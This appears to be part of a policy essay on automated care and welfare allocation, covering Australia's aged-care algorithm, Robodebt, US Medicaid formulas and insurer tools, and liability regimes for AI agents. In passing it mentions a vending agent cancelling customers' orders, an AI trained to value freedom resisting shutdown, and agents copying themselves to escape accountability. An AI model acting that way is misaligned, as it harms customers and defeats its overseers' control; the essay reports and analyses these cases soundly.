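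Liao recounts in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance had told assessors they would have an override. On 31 October 2025, just before the new system began, the department issued a revised manual that allowed overrides only for a few short-term programmes and for moves into residential care. Its talking points presented this as a clarification, which officials said rested on clear legal guidance. But the same papers include a prepared answer to the question "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement, how do we know" that the result will be right.

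Assessors could not legally choose a different level, because section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 defines who qualifies for each one and gives them no discretion. The software still had an override button because assessors needed it for the short-term programmes. The department planned to monitor how often they used it and to raise any use outside the guidance with the organisations that employ them. Those organisations hold five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion in total, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*, so they have good reason to make sure their staff follow the guidance.

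It is less clear what officials told the minister. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that released emails show the department warned the aged care minister, Sam Rae, three days before the start that assessors could not override the algorithm. The department's papers do not settle this because officials blacked out much of their discussion before releasing them. Even if the claim is true, the warning came more than a year after the budget decision.

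#### A decision-maker who cannot decide

The law still assigns the decision to a person, the assessment delegate. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, another official, replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly, and that "the decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the delegate has formal authority over a decision that the rules have already settled.

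This sets the delegate up to be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Pugh told the senators that the tool is "only as strong as the information entered into it". That is true, but it places the fault for a bad result with the person who entered the information. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, said the department had missed the point. If an assessor answers every question correctly and the result is still bad, the assessor has no wrong answer to correct.

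She could, however, change an answer on the form. With the override gone, a worried assessor controls only the form, and she has a reason to describe a client as slightly frailer than he is. The factory staff who supplied data to Ahlstrom's planning model had a similar reason to distort their figures. Any assessors who exaggerate frailty will also make the data that the department says it uses to refine the algorithm less accurate.

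#### The rise in review requests

People who disagree with their funding level have 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. By the April hearing, the department had registered about 800 requests under the new law. It had finished 181 of them and changed the decision in 24 of those, or 13%.

Liao gives later figures of 989 requests since November, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. By early June the department had finished 606. It confirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. That leaves 65 of the 606 unexplained.

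The department therefore changed the decision in 22% of the cases it had finished, or 59% of those in which it either confirmed or changed the result. Neither figure is an error rate for the algorithm, because people who ask for a review usually have more reason than others to think their result is wrong, and a reviewer may only have corrected an assessor's mistake on the form. Monthly requests rose about tenfold, but the program was new and had bad publicity, both of which would increase requests even if the results were no worse. On the other hand, many frail people who received too little will have missed the deadline or never known they could object.

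On its face, section 81-10 limits the reviewer as much as the assessor. A reviewer who finds a wrong answer can correct it and run the calculation again. But if all the answers are right and the level still looks far too low, the reviewer seems no more able to change it than the assessor was.

#### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on 26 October 2026 concluding that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that public information did not adequately explain how answers turn into results. He also found that the department had failed to comply with two recommendations of the Royal Commission on Robodebt, an earlier scandal over automated welfare debts.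 The first called for plain explanations, a way to seek review, and publication of the rules and algorithms, and the second for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

The department defended the tool by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that it had used to adjust the algorithm. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Orange City Life quotes him as writing that officials had failed to understand important parts of the legal rules they had drawn up themselves, and might still not understand them.

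Anderson also called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in the papers on the override that independent experts could examine the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". Both descriptions are fair. The calculation is simple enough for an expert to check, but the rules the government published covered only two of its three layers and left out the equations for compounding factors, so the public could not see how the whole calculation worked. The department released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson thought it still unclear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

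The Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often people received the wrong level. Orange City Life reported that many outcomes were inappropriate, a claim the investigation could not support. The Ombudsman did find enough wrong with the process to conclude that a reasonable person would lack confidence in the system's fairness. One family told his office that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) rightly notes that such testimony shows what can happen but does not measure how the system performs.

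He recommended that parliament let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, he also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications their work requires. This makes the remedy harder to carry out, because an override depends on those assessors' judgement.

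#### The government's response

The government has made small concessions. In June 2026 it created a priority route for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly failed to account for how fast they were declining. In July it announced that assessors could refer complex cases to the department. Liao explains that this lets them change the system's inputs, but the algorithm still determines the final funding. In October it announced a review route for exceptional circumstances, which should open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of that year. The department only "noted" Anderson's recommendation for a full override.

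In the Senate, a coalition of opposition, Green and independent senators passed a bill to restore the override, but the lower house had not passed it by July, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In November 2026 a Senate committee published an interim report with 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms during assessments. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that the committee extended its inquiry for another year, and that senators from the governing Labor party declined to comment on the recommendations until the final report.

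The committee's wording matters because any later review takes time, and a client whose health is failing gains little from a correct decision six months later. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, along with long waits and rising prices, among the features of the program that are "all too often accelerating decline".

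An override does not increase the funding available, however. At the end of June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for the level of help assessors had approved for them. Rae blamed providers for expanding too slowly, and a member of parliament pointed out that the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year. If places or money stay limited, each client an assessor moves up will make others wait longer, and someone still has to decide how to ration them.

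Parliament is considering a National Disability Insurance Scheme bill that would let computers make "evaluative determinations", even as the attorney-general drafts a framework to regulate automated decisions across the federal government, iTnews reports. The bill would let software exercise discretion, whereas the aged-care rules abolished discretion and left the decision to a formula.

### Robodebt

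The assessment tool is only loosely comparable to Robodebt, though critics often compare the two. The Medical Republic's *Computers still decide who gets care* points out that an assessor still interviews each older person, whereas Robodebt sent out debt notices with no human involvement in individual cases. There is a much fuller record of who knew what about Robodebt, because a Royal Commission could compel witnesses and documents. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, delivered its report in July 2023.

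The scheme looked for people who had received more in benefits than their income allowed. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office could supply only a yearly total. The program averaged this total over the year and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. A simplified example shows the mistake. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and draws the full benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights.

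1. She was entitled to 13 × $500, or $6,500. That is what she received, so she owes nothing.
2. The tax office reports $26,000 for the year. Over 26 fortnights, this comes to $1,000 each.
3. With earnings of $1,000, her benefit would have been 500 − 0.5 × 900, or $50.
4. The program concludes that the government overpaid her by $450 in each of the 13 fortnights and asks for $5,850 back.

Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings but fails for those with irregular work, who are also the most likely to move on and off benefits. It can even favour people who hide their earnings. If the same woman had hidden her wages and claimed the benefit while working, she would have owed all $6,500, but the program would still have calculated a debt of only $5,850.

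An official could have corrected the first error by asking employers for payslips, but the scheme left this to the recipients. They had to produce earnings records going back about six years, although the department had told them to keep payslips for only six months, according to Reporter.am's 2020 article *Centrelink was warned robodebts could be inaccurate more than four years ago*. If they did not produce the records, the average remained in use.

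#### The legal advice

Officials were warned about robodebt from the start. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that in 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the Department of Human Services, objected that the proposal was going forward without being tested with policy, legal or outside experts. Late that year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. The Royal Commission found that the proposal sent to Cabinet in 2015 nevertheless stated that no new law was needed. Technical staff also raised concerns during design that the debts would be inaccurate without a manual step.

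The outside checks then failed. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the question before a higher forum, but the department did not file one and went on averaging in other cases. The Ombudsman's office examined the scheme that year, and the Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the office. In 2018 a private law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department left it in draft.

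The Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser, reached the same conclusion in September 2019. That November, the department stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. Infosurhoy's *Govt warned robo-debt was illegal* quotes an email from the day of the change, in which a tax office lawyer relayed to his commissioner that such debts "are not lawful debts". The Federal Court then declared one woman's debt invalid, with the government's consent. In 2020 the government promised to refund more than 460,000 debts.

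The program's errors could have been foreseen. It did the arithmetic its designers had asked for, and several people had worked out why that arithmetic was wrong. As a tribunal member, Carney could overturn individual debts but could not change the rule that produced them. The department decided whether his reasoning would apply to anyone else.

#### Who faced consequences

The Royal Commission criticised several former ministers, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister. It found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled, which he denies. No prime minister dismissed a minister over the scheme. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had together broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Officials still employed could face penalties such as a fine or demotion.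 The public finding was the only consequence for those who had retired or resigned, including two former heads of department.

Holmes also named some people in a sealed chapter and referred them to other bodies. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people she had referred to it. After an outside inspector criticised how it had reached that decision, the commission investigated them, and in March 2026 it published its investigation as *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The commission can make findings and pass evidence to prosecutors, but it cannot punish anyone itself.

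A later Australian case had a different cause. Parliament had changed the law, and the agencies had not made sure their processes and computers followed it. As a result, between April 2022 and July 2024, a government system automatically cancelled job seekers' payments without the oversight the law required. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found this unlawful. In effect, the system kept applying its old mandate after the principal had adopted a new one, as some trading agents did in the tests by Menon and colleagues.

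### Home-care formulas in Arkansas and Idaho

Medicaid, the American public health programme for people with low incomes, pays for help with washing, dressing and eating at home. Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their judgement to decide how many hours of help a person needed. That year the state's Department of Human Services switched to a formula that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment and gave each group a fixed number of hours.

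In 2018, Colin Lecher reported in The Verge that Tammy Dobbs, a recipient with cerebral palsy, had lost 24 of her 56 weekly care hours although her condition had not improved. She could not find out why. Lawyers who sued the state later discovered that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy, affecting hundreds of people. Recipients had received notice of the cuts, but the notice could not help them find an error in the code.

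The leading state case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), concerned the rule-making procedure rather than that error. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting Bradley Ledgerwood and other recipients because they were likely to show that the department had adopted the formula improperly. The department's public notice had not made clear that a formula would replace the nurses' judgement. In 2018 the trial court barred the department from using the formula until it adopted the rule correctly.

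A procedural defect like this is easy to repair. The department could in principle have published a better notice and brought back the same formula with the same hours, and the ruling would not have settled whether 32 hours was enough for Dobbs. The state moved to a different assessment system in 2019. Still, the recipients needed a court order to keep their care, and they won one on the procedural claim without a long dispute between experts over how many hours each of them needed. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast described how legislators use procedure to hold agencies to a bargain, but in this case the recipients used it to protect their own care.

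Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare used a budget tool to set how much it would spend on care for each adult with a developmental disability. When many budgets fell in 2011, recipients asked how the tool worked, and the department called it a trade secret. The recipients sued, and in *K.W. v. Armstrong* a federal court ordered the department to disclose the formula.

Disclosure let experts for the recipients see how officials had built the tool from historical records, after discarding many of them as incomplete or unreliable. In 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill held that the tool was too unreliable to satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment before the state takes away something a person is entitled to. He also found that individual appeals did not cure the problem, because many class members needed help to appeal and the department had not ensured they had it. The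 parties settled in 2017, and Idaho agreed to develop a new method.

Of the two cases, only the Idaho judgment contains a finding about the quality of the formula, though they are sometimes cited together as proof that algorithms make bad care decisions. The Idaho court decided whether the process was reliable enough to be lawful and did not calculate what each person should have received.

### Insurers and contractors who keep part of the savings

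When an agency cuts care by mistake, the savings go to the public budget and not to its officials. Private companies now make or advise on many such decisions, and some keep part of the savings.

Medicare covers Americans aged 65 and over. Many choose a private plan, and the government pays the insurer a set amount per member. The insurer pays for care, so it generally saves money when a patient leaves a nursing home earlier. In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, over a program called nH Predict. The program compares a patient with past cases and predicts how long they will need care after leaving hospital.

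The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth used these predictions to override doctors and end payment early, and that managers pressed staff to keep stays close to the predicted length. UnitedHealth denies this, saying that the program only guides planning and that its medical staff decide on coverage under Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. At that stage a court decides only whether the allegations would amount to a legal wrong if they were true, so the ruling is not evidence that they are true.

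The best-known number in the case is an "error rate" of 90%, which the families infer from the share of appealed refusals that UnitedHealth or an outside reviewer reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals, and 180 of those refusals would be found wrong. The other 99,800 would go unreviewed, so the true number of wrong refusals could be anything from 180 to 99,980.

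A 2024 report by the Democratic majority of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that UnitedHealth's plans refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The company was also automating more of the process in those years, but automation may not have caused the rise. A company that wants to refuse more requests can buy software and change its instructions to staff at the same time.

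#### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare's traditional plan has rarely required approval before treatment. In January 2026, the agency that runs it began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a six-year pilot in six states. Technology companies use AI and other software to screen requests for certain treatments that the agency considers prone to waste or fraud, such as some skin substitutes for wounds and nerve-stimulating implants. The companies receive a share of the spending their reviews prevent.

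In Holmström's terms, the agency pays its delegate a share b of the measured result on one task. If a company earned, for illustration, 15% of averted spending, refusing a $10,000 treatment would earn it $1,500 whether or not the patient needed it. As safeguards, the agency requires that a licensed clinician make any recommendation to refuse payment, lets providers resubmit a request or appeal, and adjusts the companies' pay for the quality of their work.

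Whether the safeguards are enough depends on how often wrong refusals are discovered. Suppose an appeal or audit exposes one wrong refusal in five, and the company then loses its $1,500 and pays a penalty F. It keeps the money in the other four cases, so it gains an average of 0.8 × 1,500 − 0.2F per wrong refusal. The penalty has to exceed $6,000 before wrong refusals lose the company money. If only 0.2% were discovered, the share of patients said to appeal in the UnitedHealth case, the penalty would have to exceed about $748,000. Doctors and hospitals in WISeR are likely to appeal more often than sick patients would, because their own income is at stake. The calculation also leaves out clinicians' conscience and professional duties, which may restrain the company even without a contractual incentive.

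It is too early to conclude that WISeR refuses necessary care. The older arrangement was also biased, since a doctor paid per procedure has a reason to perform too many, and some treatments in the pilot can harm patients who do not need them. But the design does show how a government can pay a delegate in a way that rewards wrongful refusals and rely on appeals to catch them.

### The cases side by side

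The nH Predict entries are based on the lawsuit's allegations, which UnitedHealth denies, and the WISeR entries describe the pilot's design. "Errors" means wrong refusals, cuts or debts.

| Case | Who set the rule | Who could explain a result | Who could reverse it | Who gained from errors | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Assessment Tool | The Australian government | The department, which withheld part of the formula | Internal reviewers, apparently within the same rules | The aged-care budget | Older people and their families |
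| Robodebt | Officials, with ministers' approval | Officials and their lawyers | The department; a tribunal, one debt at a time | The welfare budget, until the refunds | Recipients, then taxpayers |
| Arkansas | The state agency, with a formula from outside | Specialists, once lawyers had questioned them | State courts, by stopping the formula | The Medicaid budget | People who lost hours of care |
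| Idaho | The state agency | The agency, which first claimed a trade secret | Hearing officers for one budget; a federal court for the tool | The Medicaid budget | Adults with disabilities |
| nH Predict | A UnitedHealth subsidiary | The subsidiary | The insurer; Medicare's appeal reviewers | The insurer | Patients who paid themselves or went without |
| WISeR | Medicare for coverage; contractors for the software | The contractors | Contractors' clinicians; Medicare's appeal reviewers | Medicare and the contractor | Patients and their doctors |

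In all six cases, someone could explain the result, but that person seldom met the person it affected. The caseworker or assessor who did meet the affected person could not change the rule. The body that set the rule stood to gain when it was too harsh, at least until a court or a government ordered refunds, so it had little financial reason to look for errors.

Money was only part of the explanation. Australian officials also sincerely argued for consistency, and the Arkansas department argued that different nurses had treated similar people differently. People who believe a formula has just removed bias from the system will be slow to see complaints as evidence against it.

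### Cases that never reach an inquiry

Six notorious cases cannot show how often automated allocation goes wrong, because governments hold Royal Commissions only into formulas that have failed. Governments have used fixed rules to calculate pensions and taxes for decades, and most of these calculations never come before a judge.

The records also contain little about the people whom the formulas replaced. Pugh told the Senate hearing that under Australia's old system, people with similar needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors approved about 20% to 25% of home-care packages at the highest of four levels, but in some jurisdictions the figure reached 60%. Part of that gap may reflect older or sicker populations, and Pugh was defending the new system when he cited it. Still, differences in need are unlikely to explain the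 whole gap. An older person who received too little help because of a strict assessor suffered much the same harm as one whom an algorithm placed too low, but she had no reason to suspect a pattern and no program to blame.

Complaints can increase even when a formula makes fewer mistakes. Suppose human assessors put 20 people in every 100 at the wrong level, ten too high and ten too low. A formula replaces them and misplaces only 12, all of them too low. Total errors fall by 40%, but the number of people with a reason to complain rises from ten to 12, and all 12 can complain about the same thing. To find out whether the Australian tool did better or worse than the assessors it overruled, researchers would need independent clinicians to judge the needs of a sample of applicants without seeing the result, and would then have to compare those judgements with both the algorithm's level and the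 one an assessor would have chosen.

Errors that favour recipients are even less likely to surface. An update to Australia's pension software in June 2010 introduced a fault that overpaid people by a total of $19.8 million over a decade, according to iTnews' *Services Australia to document 40 years of business rules*. The agency had trained its staff to trust the system's calculations and had no process for checking them independently. It also had no document listing the rules the system applied to age pensions, so an official who doubted a payment had nothing to check it against. After an audit, the agency agreed to write the rules down.

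## Liability and insurance: who pays for a bad allocation

Legal liability for harm gives people a reason to prevent it, but that reason is weak if they own much less than the harm would cost. Shavell (1986) worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

Suppose a city hires a small company with €500,000 in assets to run its repair-fund program. Each year there is a 10% chance that a fault makes the program wrongly refuse many people, whose homes then suffer €10 million of damage before anyone notices. Thorough testing would cost €200,000 a year and cut the chance to 2%. Assume for now that the law makes the company liable for all of the damage.

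1. Testing reduces the expected damage from €1 million a year to €200,000. It is therefore worth €800,000 to society, four times what it costs.
2. The company can never pay more than €500,000. It expects to lose €50,000 a year if it does not test and €10,000 if it does.
3. Testing saves the company €40,000 and costs it €200,000, so the company does not test.

Larger awards would not give the company more reason to test, because it loses the same €500,000 whether it owes €10 million or €50 million. Testing would pay for itself only if the company had more than €2.5 million to lose. An AI agent has no assets, so testing would save it nothing.

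Low assets also distort the company's decision about whether to take on the work. Even with testing, the program costs society €400,000 a year, half in testing and half in expected damage, so it is worth running only if its benefits exceed that amount. But the company expects to lose only €50,000, so it will accept the contract for any profit above that. Shavell's own example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

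These figures assume strict liability, under which the company pays however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a company that has tested properly owes nothing. Testing then removes the whole 10% risk of losing its assets, so testing is worth its cost once those assets exceed €2 million. The negligence rule therefore gives a new reason to test only to companies with assets between €2 million and €2.5 million. The rule also requires a court that can tell good testing from bad, and it leaves the victims of a careful company without compensation.

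The company has little reason to insure itself voluntarily. If it tests, a fair premium for €10 million of cover is €200,000 a year. But 95% of that premium would pay for losses that the company could otherwise leave to its victims.

Some injurers escape liability because nobody identifies them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate this problem from the inability to pay, which earlier writers had often treated as the same thing. A company with €10 million that victims can trace only one time in 20 has the same €40,000 incentive to test as the poor company, but it needs a different solution, because good records make a company easier to trace while extra capital makes it better able to pay. People whom a program wrongly refuses may face both problems, since many never learn that it made a mistake.

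### Liability of the deployer

The law could make the city pay for harm done by a program that decides on its behalf, much as employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. If the city can afford €10 million, testing lowers its expected bill by €800,000 a year, so it will write testing into the contract and pay the extra €200,000. The company's lack of money then no longer matters, as long as the city can check that the testing took place.

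A private deployer can undo this by moving the program into a subsidiary with few assets. A large firm that tests the program might bear a total cost of €400,000 a year. If it instead gives the program to a subsidiary that has €500,000 and does no testing, it expects to lose only €50,000. The move saves the firm €350,000 but raises the cost to society from €400,000 to €1 million. Courts seldom make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts, so legislators who want to prevent this have to make the parent liable by statute or require the subsidiary to hold more money.

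Agency law, which governs people who act for others, already sets out when a principal, the party they act for, must pay. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law. Under the Restatement, a principal is liable for wrongs it authorised and for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training or supervising the agent. A similar rule for AI would let victims sue a city for choosing an untested program, even if nobody at the city knew about the program's individual refusals.

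A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs often depends on how much control it has over the agent. Kolt warns that applying this rule naively to AI would reward deployers for supervising less. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom he quotes, offer a principle that would remove this reward: nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with an AI agent. Kolt also doubts whether liability should stop at foreseeable harm when the software's behaviour is hard to foresee.

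Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more sceptical about applying these rules directly to software. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act under a principal's control, and a program cannot agree to anything. They instead use agency law to identify problems for engineers to solve, such as an agent exceeding its authority.

Their account of authority is useful when a mandate is vague. Suppose an employer tells an assistant only to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and the assistant picks a $150 courier over $75 post. The employer must reimburse the cost, because someone who leaves the method open implicitly authorises any reasonable one. By the same logic, a council that tells a program only to help "the worst homes" has little ground to disown a reasonable award it dislikes.

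Agency law also protects outsiders. If principals could keep their agents' good bargains and disown the bad ones, nobody could safely deal with an agent. Andon Labs's vending agent did something close to this when it cancelled discount orders that customers had already placed. Desai and Riedl also mention Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$650, plus interest and fees.

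A person who contracts with an AI agent can therefore make some use of agency law. It is less useful to the couple with the leaking roof, who made no contract with anyone.

### Liability of the developer

The developer is often better placed than the deployer to find a fault. Suppose 20 cities use the same program, and a more elaborate test costs €2 million but cuts each city's risk of causing €10 million in damage from 10% to 2%. No city would pay for the test alone, because each would save only €800,000 in expected damages. A developer liable to the victims in all 20 cities would save €16 million.

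But a developer cannot prevent every harm, because the city chooses the cutoff score, cleans its own data and decides how many refusals a caseworker has to check. Suppose the €200,000 of care in the first example consists of €100,000 of testing by the developer and €100,000 of checking by the city, and each reduces the risk by four percentage points. If the developer bears 80% of the liability, testing cuts its expected liability by €320,000. Checking would cut the city's by only €80,000, which is less than the checking costs, so the city does not check. For both to take care, each has to bear at least a quarter of the liability.

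Kolt suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. These can be different parties, such as when only a small developer can inspect the program but only the city has money. The city could then pay the victims and require the developer by contract to take care.

Strict duties for developers may also change who builds the software. Kolt considers a rule, modelled on agency law, that holds specialised agents to a higher standard than general-purpose ones. It seems reasonable to expect more of a program sold for awarding care than of a general chatbot. But large companies might respond by selling only general models and leaving the specialised versions to small firms. Because these firms have fewer assets to lose, the judgment-proof problem would return in the products that make allocation decisions.

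### Compulsory insurance

A legislature can require the small company to hold €10 million of insurance before it runs the program. If the insurer can see whether the company tests, a fair premium is €200,000 a year with testing and €1 million without. Testing then saves the company €800,000 in premiums, the same amount it would save a rich company. The premium and testing together cost the company €400,000, and its victims can recover everything they lose.

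Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that insurance can weaken the incentive to take care if the insurer cannot observe that care. Suppose the law requires only €3 million of cover, and the insurer, unable to check whether the company tests its system, assumes it does not. The insurer charges €300,000, which leaves the company with €200,000 to lose if the fault occurs. Testing therefore saves the company €16,000, less than half of what it saved without insurance. The requirement still makes the company face more of the cost of its activity, and it lets victims recover €3.2 million instead of €500,000.

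Full cover would remove even the €16,000, because the company would have nothing at stake. The insurer would charge €1 million, the company could not pay, and the program would not run. That might be a good outcome if the company were reckless, but a careful company that could not prove its care would also be unable to run its program. Shavell also points out that a strict requirement excludes people with few assets whose activity is worth more than the harm it risks. A tenants' charity with €150,000 could not afford even the lower premium, however useful its program was.

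An insurer can confirm that a company bought a testing service, kept its logs and ran its allocation program on a set of sample cases. It will have a harder time telling whether caseworkers read the files before approving them. Shavell drew a similar distinction in 1986 between safety devices, which insurers can verify easily, and people's behaviour, which they often cannot.

Insurers may also refuse to sell the cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because many customers may depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 100 cities, each with a 2% chance a year of a €10 million claim. If the faults are independent, it should expect about two claims a year and will almost never see more than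 ten. But if all the cities use one program with the same hidden fault, it should expect no claims in 98 years out of 100 and €1 billion of claims in each of the other two. Claims average €20 million a year in both cases, but an insurer with €100 million could almost always pay the independent claims and could not pay €1 billion in a single year.

If nobody sells cover, compulsory insurance amounts to a ban. A government can act as the insurer of last resort, but it then has to charge riskier programs more. Shavell notes a parallel in banking, where government insurance that costs the same for every bank gives banks a reason to make riskier loans.

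### A posted bond

A bond removes the need to monitor the company. Suppose its owners must raise its funds to €3 million and deposit them in an account from which a court can pay victims. The owners lose the deposit if the harm occurs, so testing now saves them 8% of €3 million, or €240,000. They therefore test, and they can judge for themselves how to avoid the harm.

The bond can be much smaller than the possible harm and still induce care. But it compensates victims only up to its own size, so €7 million of the damage here would go unpaid. It also ties up capital, and Shavell's objection about excluding useful operators with little money applies again. For this reason, the best minimum in his model is always below the full harm.

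The money at stake has to belong to someone who controls the risk. If the owners have only €500,000 at stake and a bank guarantees the rest, testing is worth the same €40,000 to them as at the start. The bank becomes the insurer and has to do the inspecting. A single bond covering ten programs has a similar weakness, because once the first failure uses it up, the owners have nothing left to lose on the other nine.

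| Arrangement | What testing saves whoever decides on it | Do they test? | Most that victims can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent without assets | Nothing | No | Nothing |
| Company or subsidiary with €500,000 | €40,000 | No | €500,000 |
| Deployer or developer with ample funds | €800,000 | Yes | €10 million |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can check | €800,000 | Yes | €10 million |
| €3 million of insurance, and the insurer cannot check | €16,000 | No | €3.2 million |
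| €3 million bond from the owners' own money | €240,000 | Yes | €3 million |

### Could the AI agent itself be liable?

Some scholars want to fill the empty first row by giving AI agents something to lose. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib make the most detailed case for this in *How to Count AIs* (2026).

1. AI agents take many decisions that no human reviews. Their goals emerge from training, instructions and circumstances that no single person controls. Even a careful owner will therefore fail to prevent some harms.
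2. A system that pursues goals changes course when it meets obstacles or costs. A penalty that makes a harmful route more expensive should therefore alter its behaviour, whether or not it is conscious.
3. The penalty has to reach the right agent. If Anna always takes the punishment for what her identical twin Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, then Betty has no reason to behave. AI agents are much harder to tell apart than twins because they can copy themselves, merge and disappear.
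4. The law should therefore create an "A-corp", a company that AI agents run and identifiable humans own. It could hold money and computing power, make contracts and be a defendant in court. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate.
5. Almost any goal requires resources. The agents in charge would therefore guard the company's assets, share control only with agents that have the same goals, and avoid conduct that leads to damages.

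Human employees remain liable for their own wrongs even when their employer is liable too, and Arbel and colleagues ask readers to imagine a legal system that could punish only Walmart for anything its staff did. Replacing a caseworker with a program does remove one defendant. But few caseworkers could pay €10 million either, and their conscience and the risk of losing their job restrain them more often than the threat of a lawsuit.

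There is some evidence that models respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models react as legal payoffs change. But the payoffs are part of the scenario, so the simulation does not show whether an agent handling thousands of cases would detect a legal risk in the first place. Anthropic's shop agent was told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and it still sold metal cubes at a loss. Kolt argues that many failures of AI agents are failures of competence rather than motivation, and a penalty cannot deter a mistake that the agent does not detect.

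Kolt raises a further difficulty by quoting the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "[r]obots don't necessarily care about money". A developer could train an agent to care about its own funds, but this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control, because the agent would have a reason to put those funds ahead of its principal's interests. Similarly, an agent trained to value its own freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

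The A-corp is meant to avoid some of this, since its agents would value money only as a means to their goals. But an A-corp with €500,000 in assets would still have the same €40,000 financial incentive to prevent the €10 million harm as any other company with the same assets. It would need compulsory insurance or a bond, which would also work for an ordinary company.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar proposal with a different argument. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an AI agent could owe damages without having a vote. Its model is maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, even though nobody thinks the ship is conscious. An AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers could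 outlive its owner, and a court could then similarly seize its funds or shut it down.

Some proposals revive the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for an enslaved person to trade with. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. A digital version would require each AI agent to have registered capital or insurance. Critics fear that such schemes would shield owners, as the Roman one did. If the fund holds €500,000 and the owner risks nothing else, the law deliberately creates an accountability gap for any larger loss. Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold an A-corp's owners responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm, so owners would still face some threat of liability. Victims would still have to find out what the owners knew and prove that they should have acted.

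Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could also escape by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, much as a dishonest trader closes one company and opens another. They suggest permanent identifiers, deposits that an agent forfeits for violations, and records of which agent created which. These measures would require a lot of administration, and someone would have to be accountable for the registry.

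The proposal is probably not worth the trouble for most allocation decisions. Agents without an identifiable owner do leave a gap in liability, but the council knows which program it bought and from whom. The more useful half of the proposal is what Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity, the ability to trace each action to a responsible human. It addresses cases where the defendant cannot be found, and it does not depend on fines deterring software.

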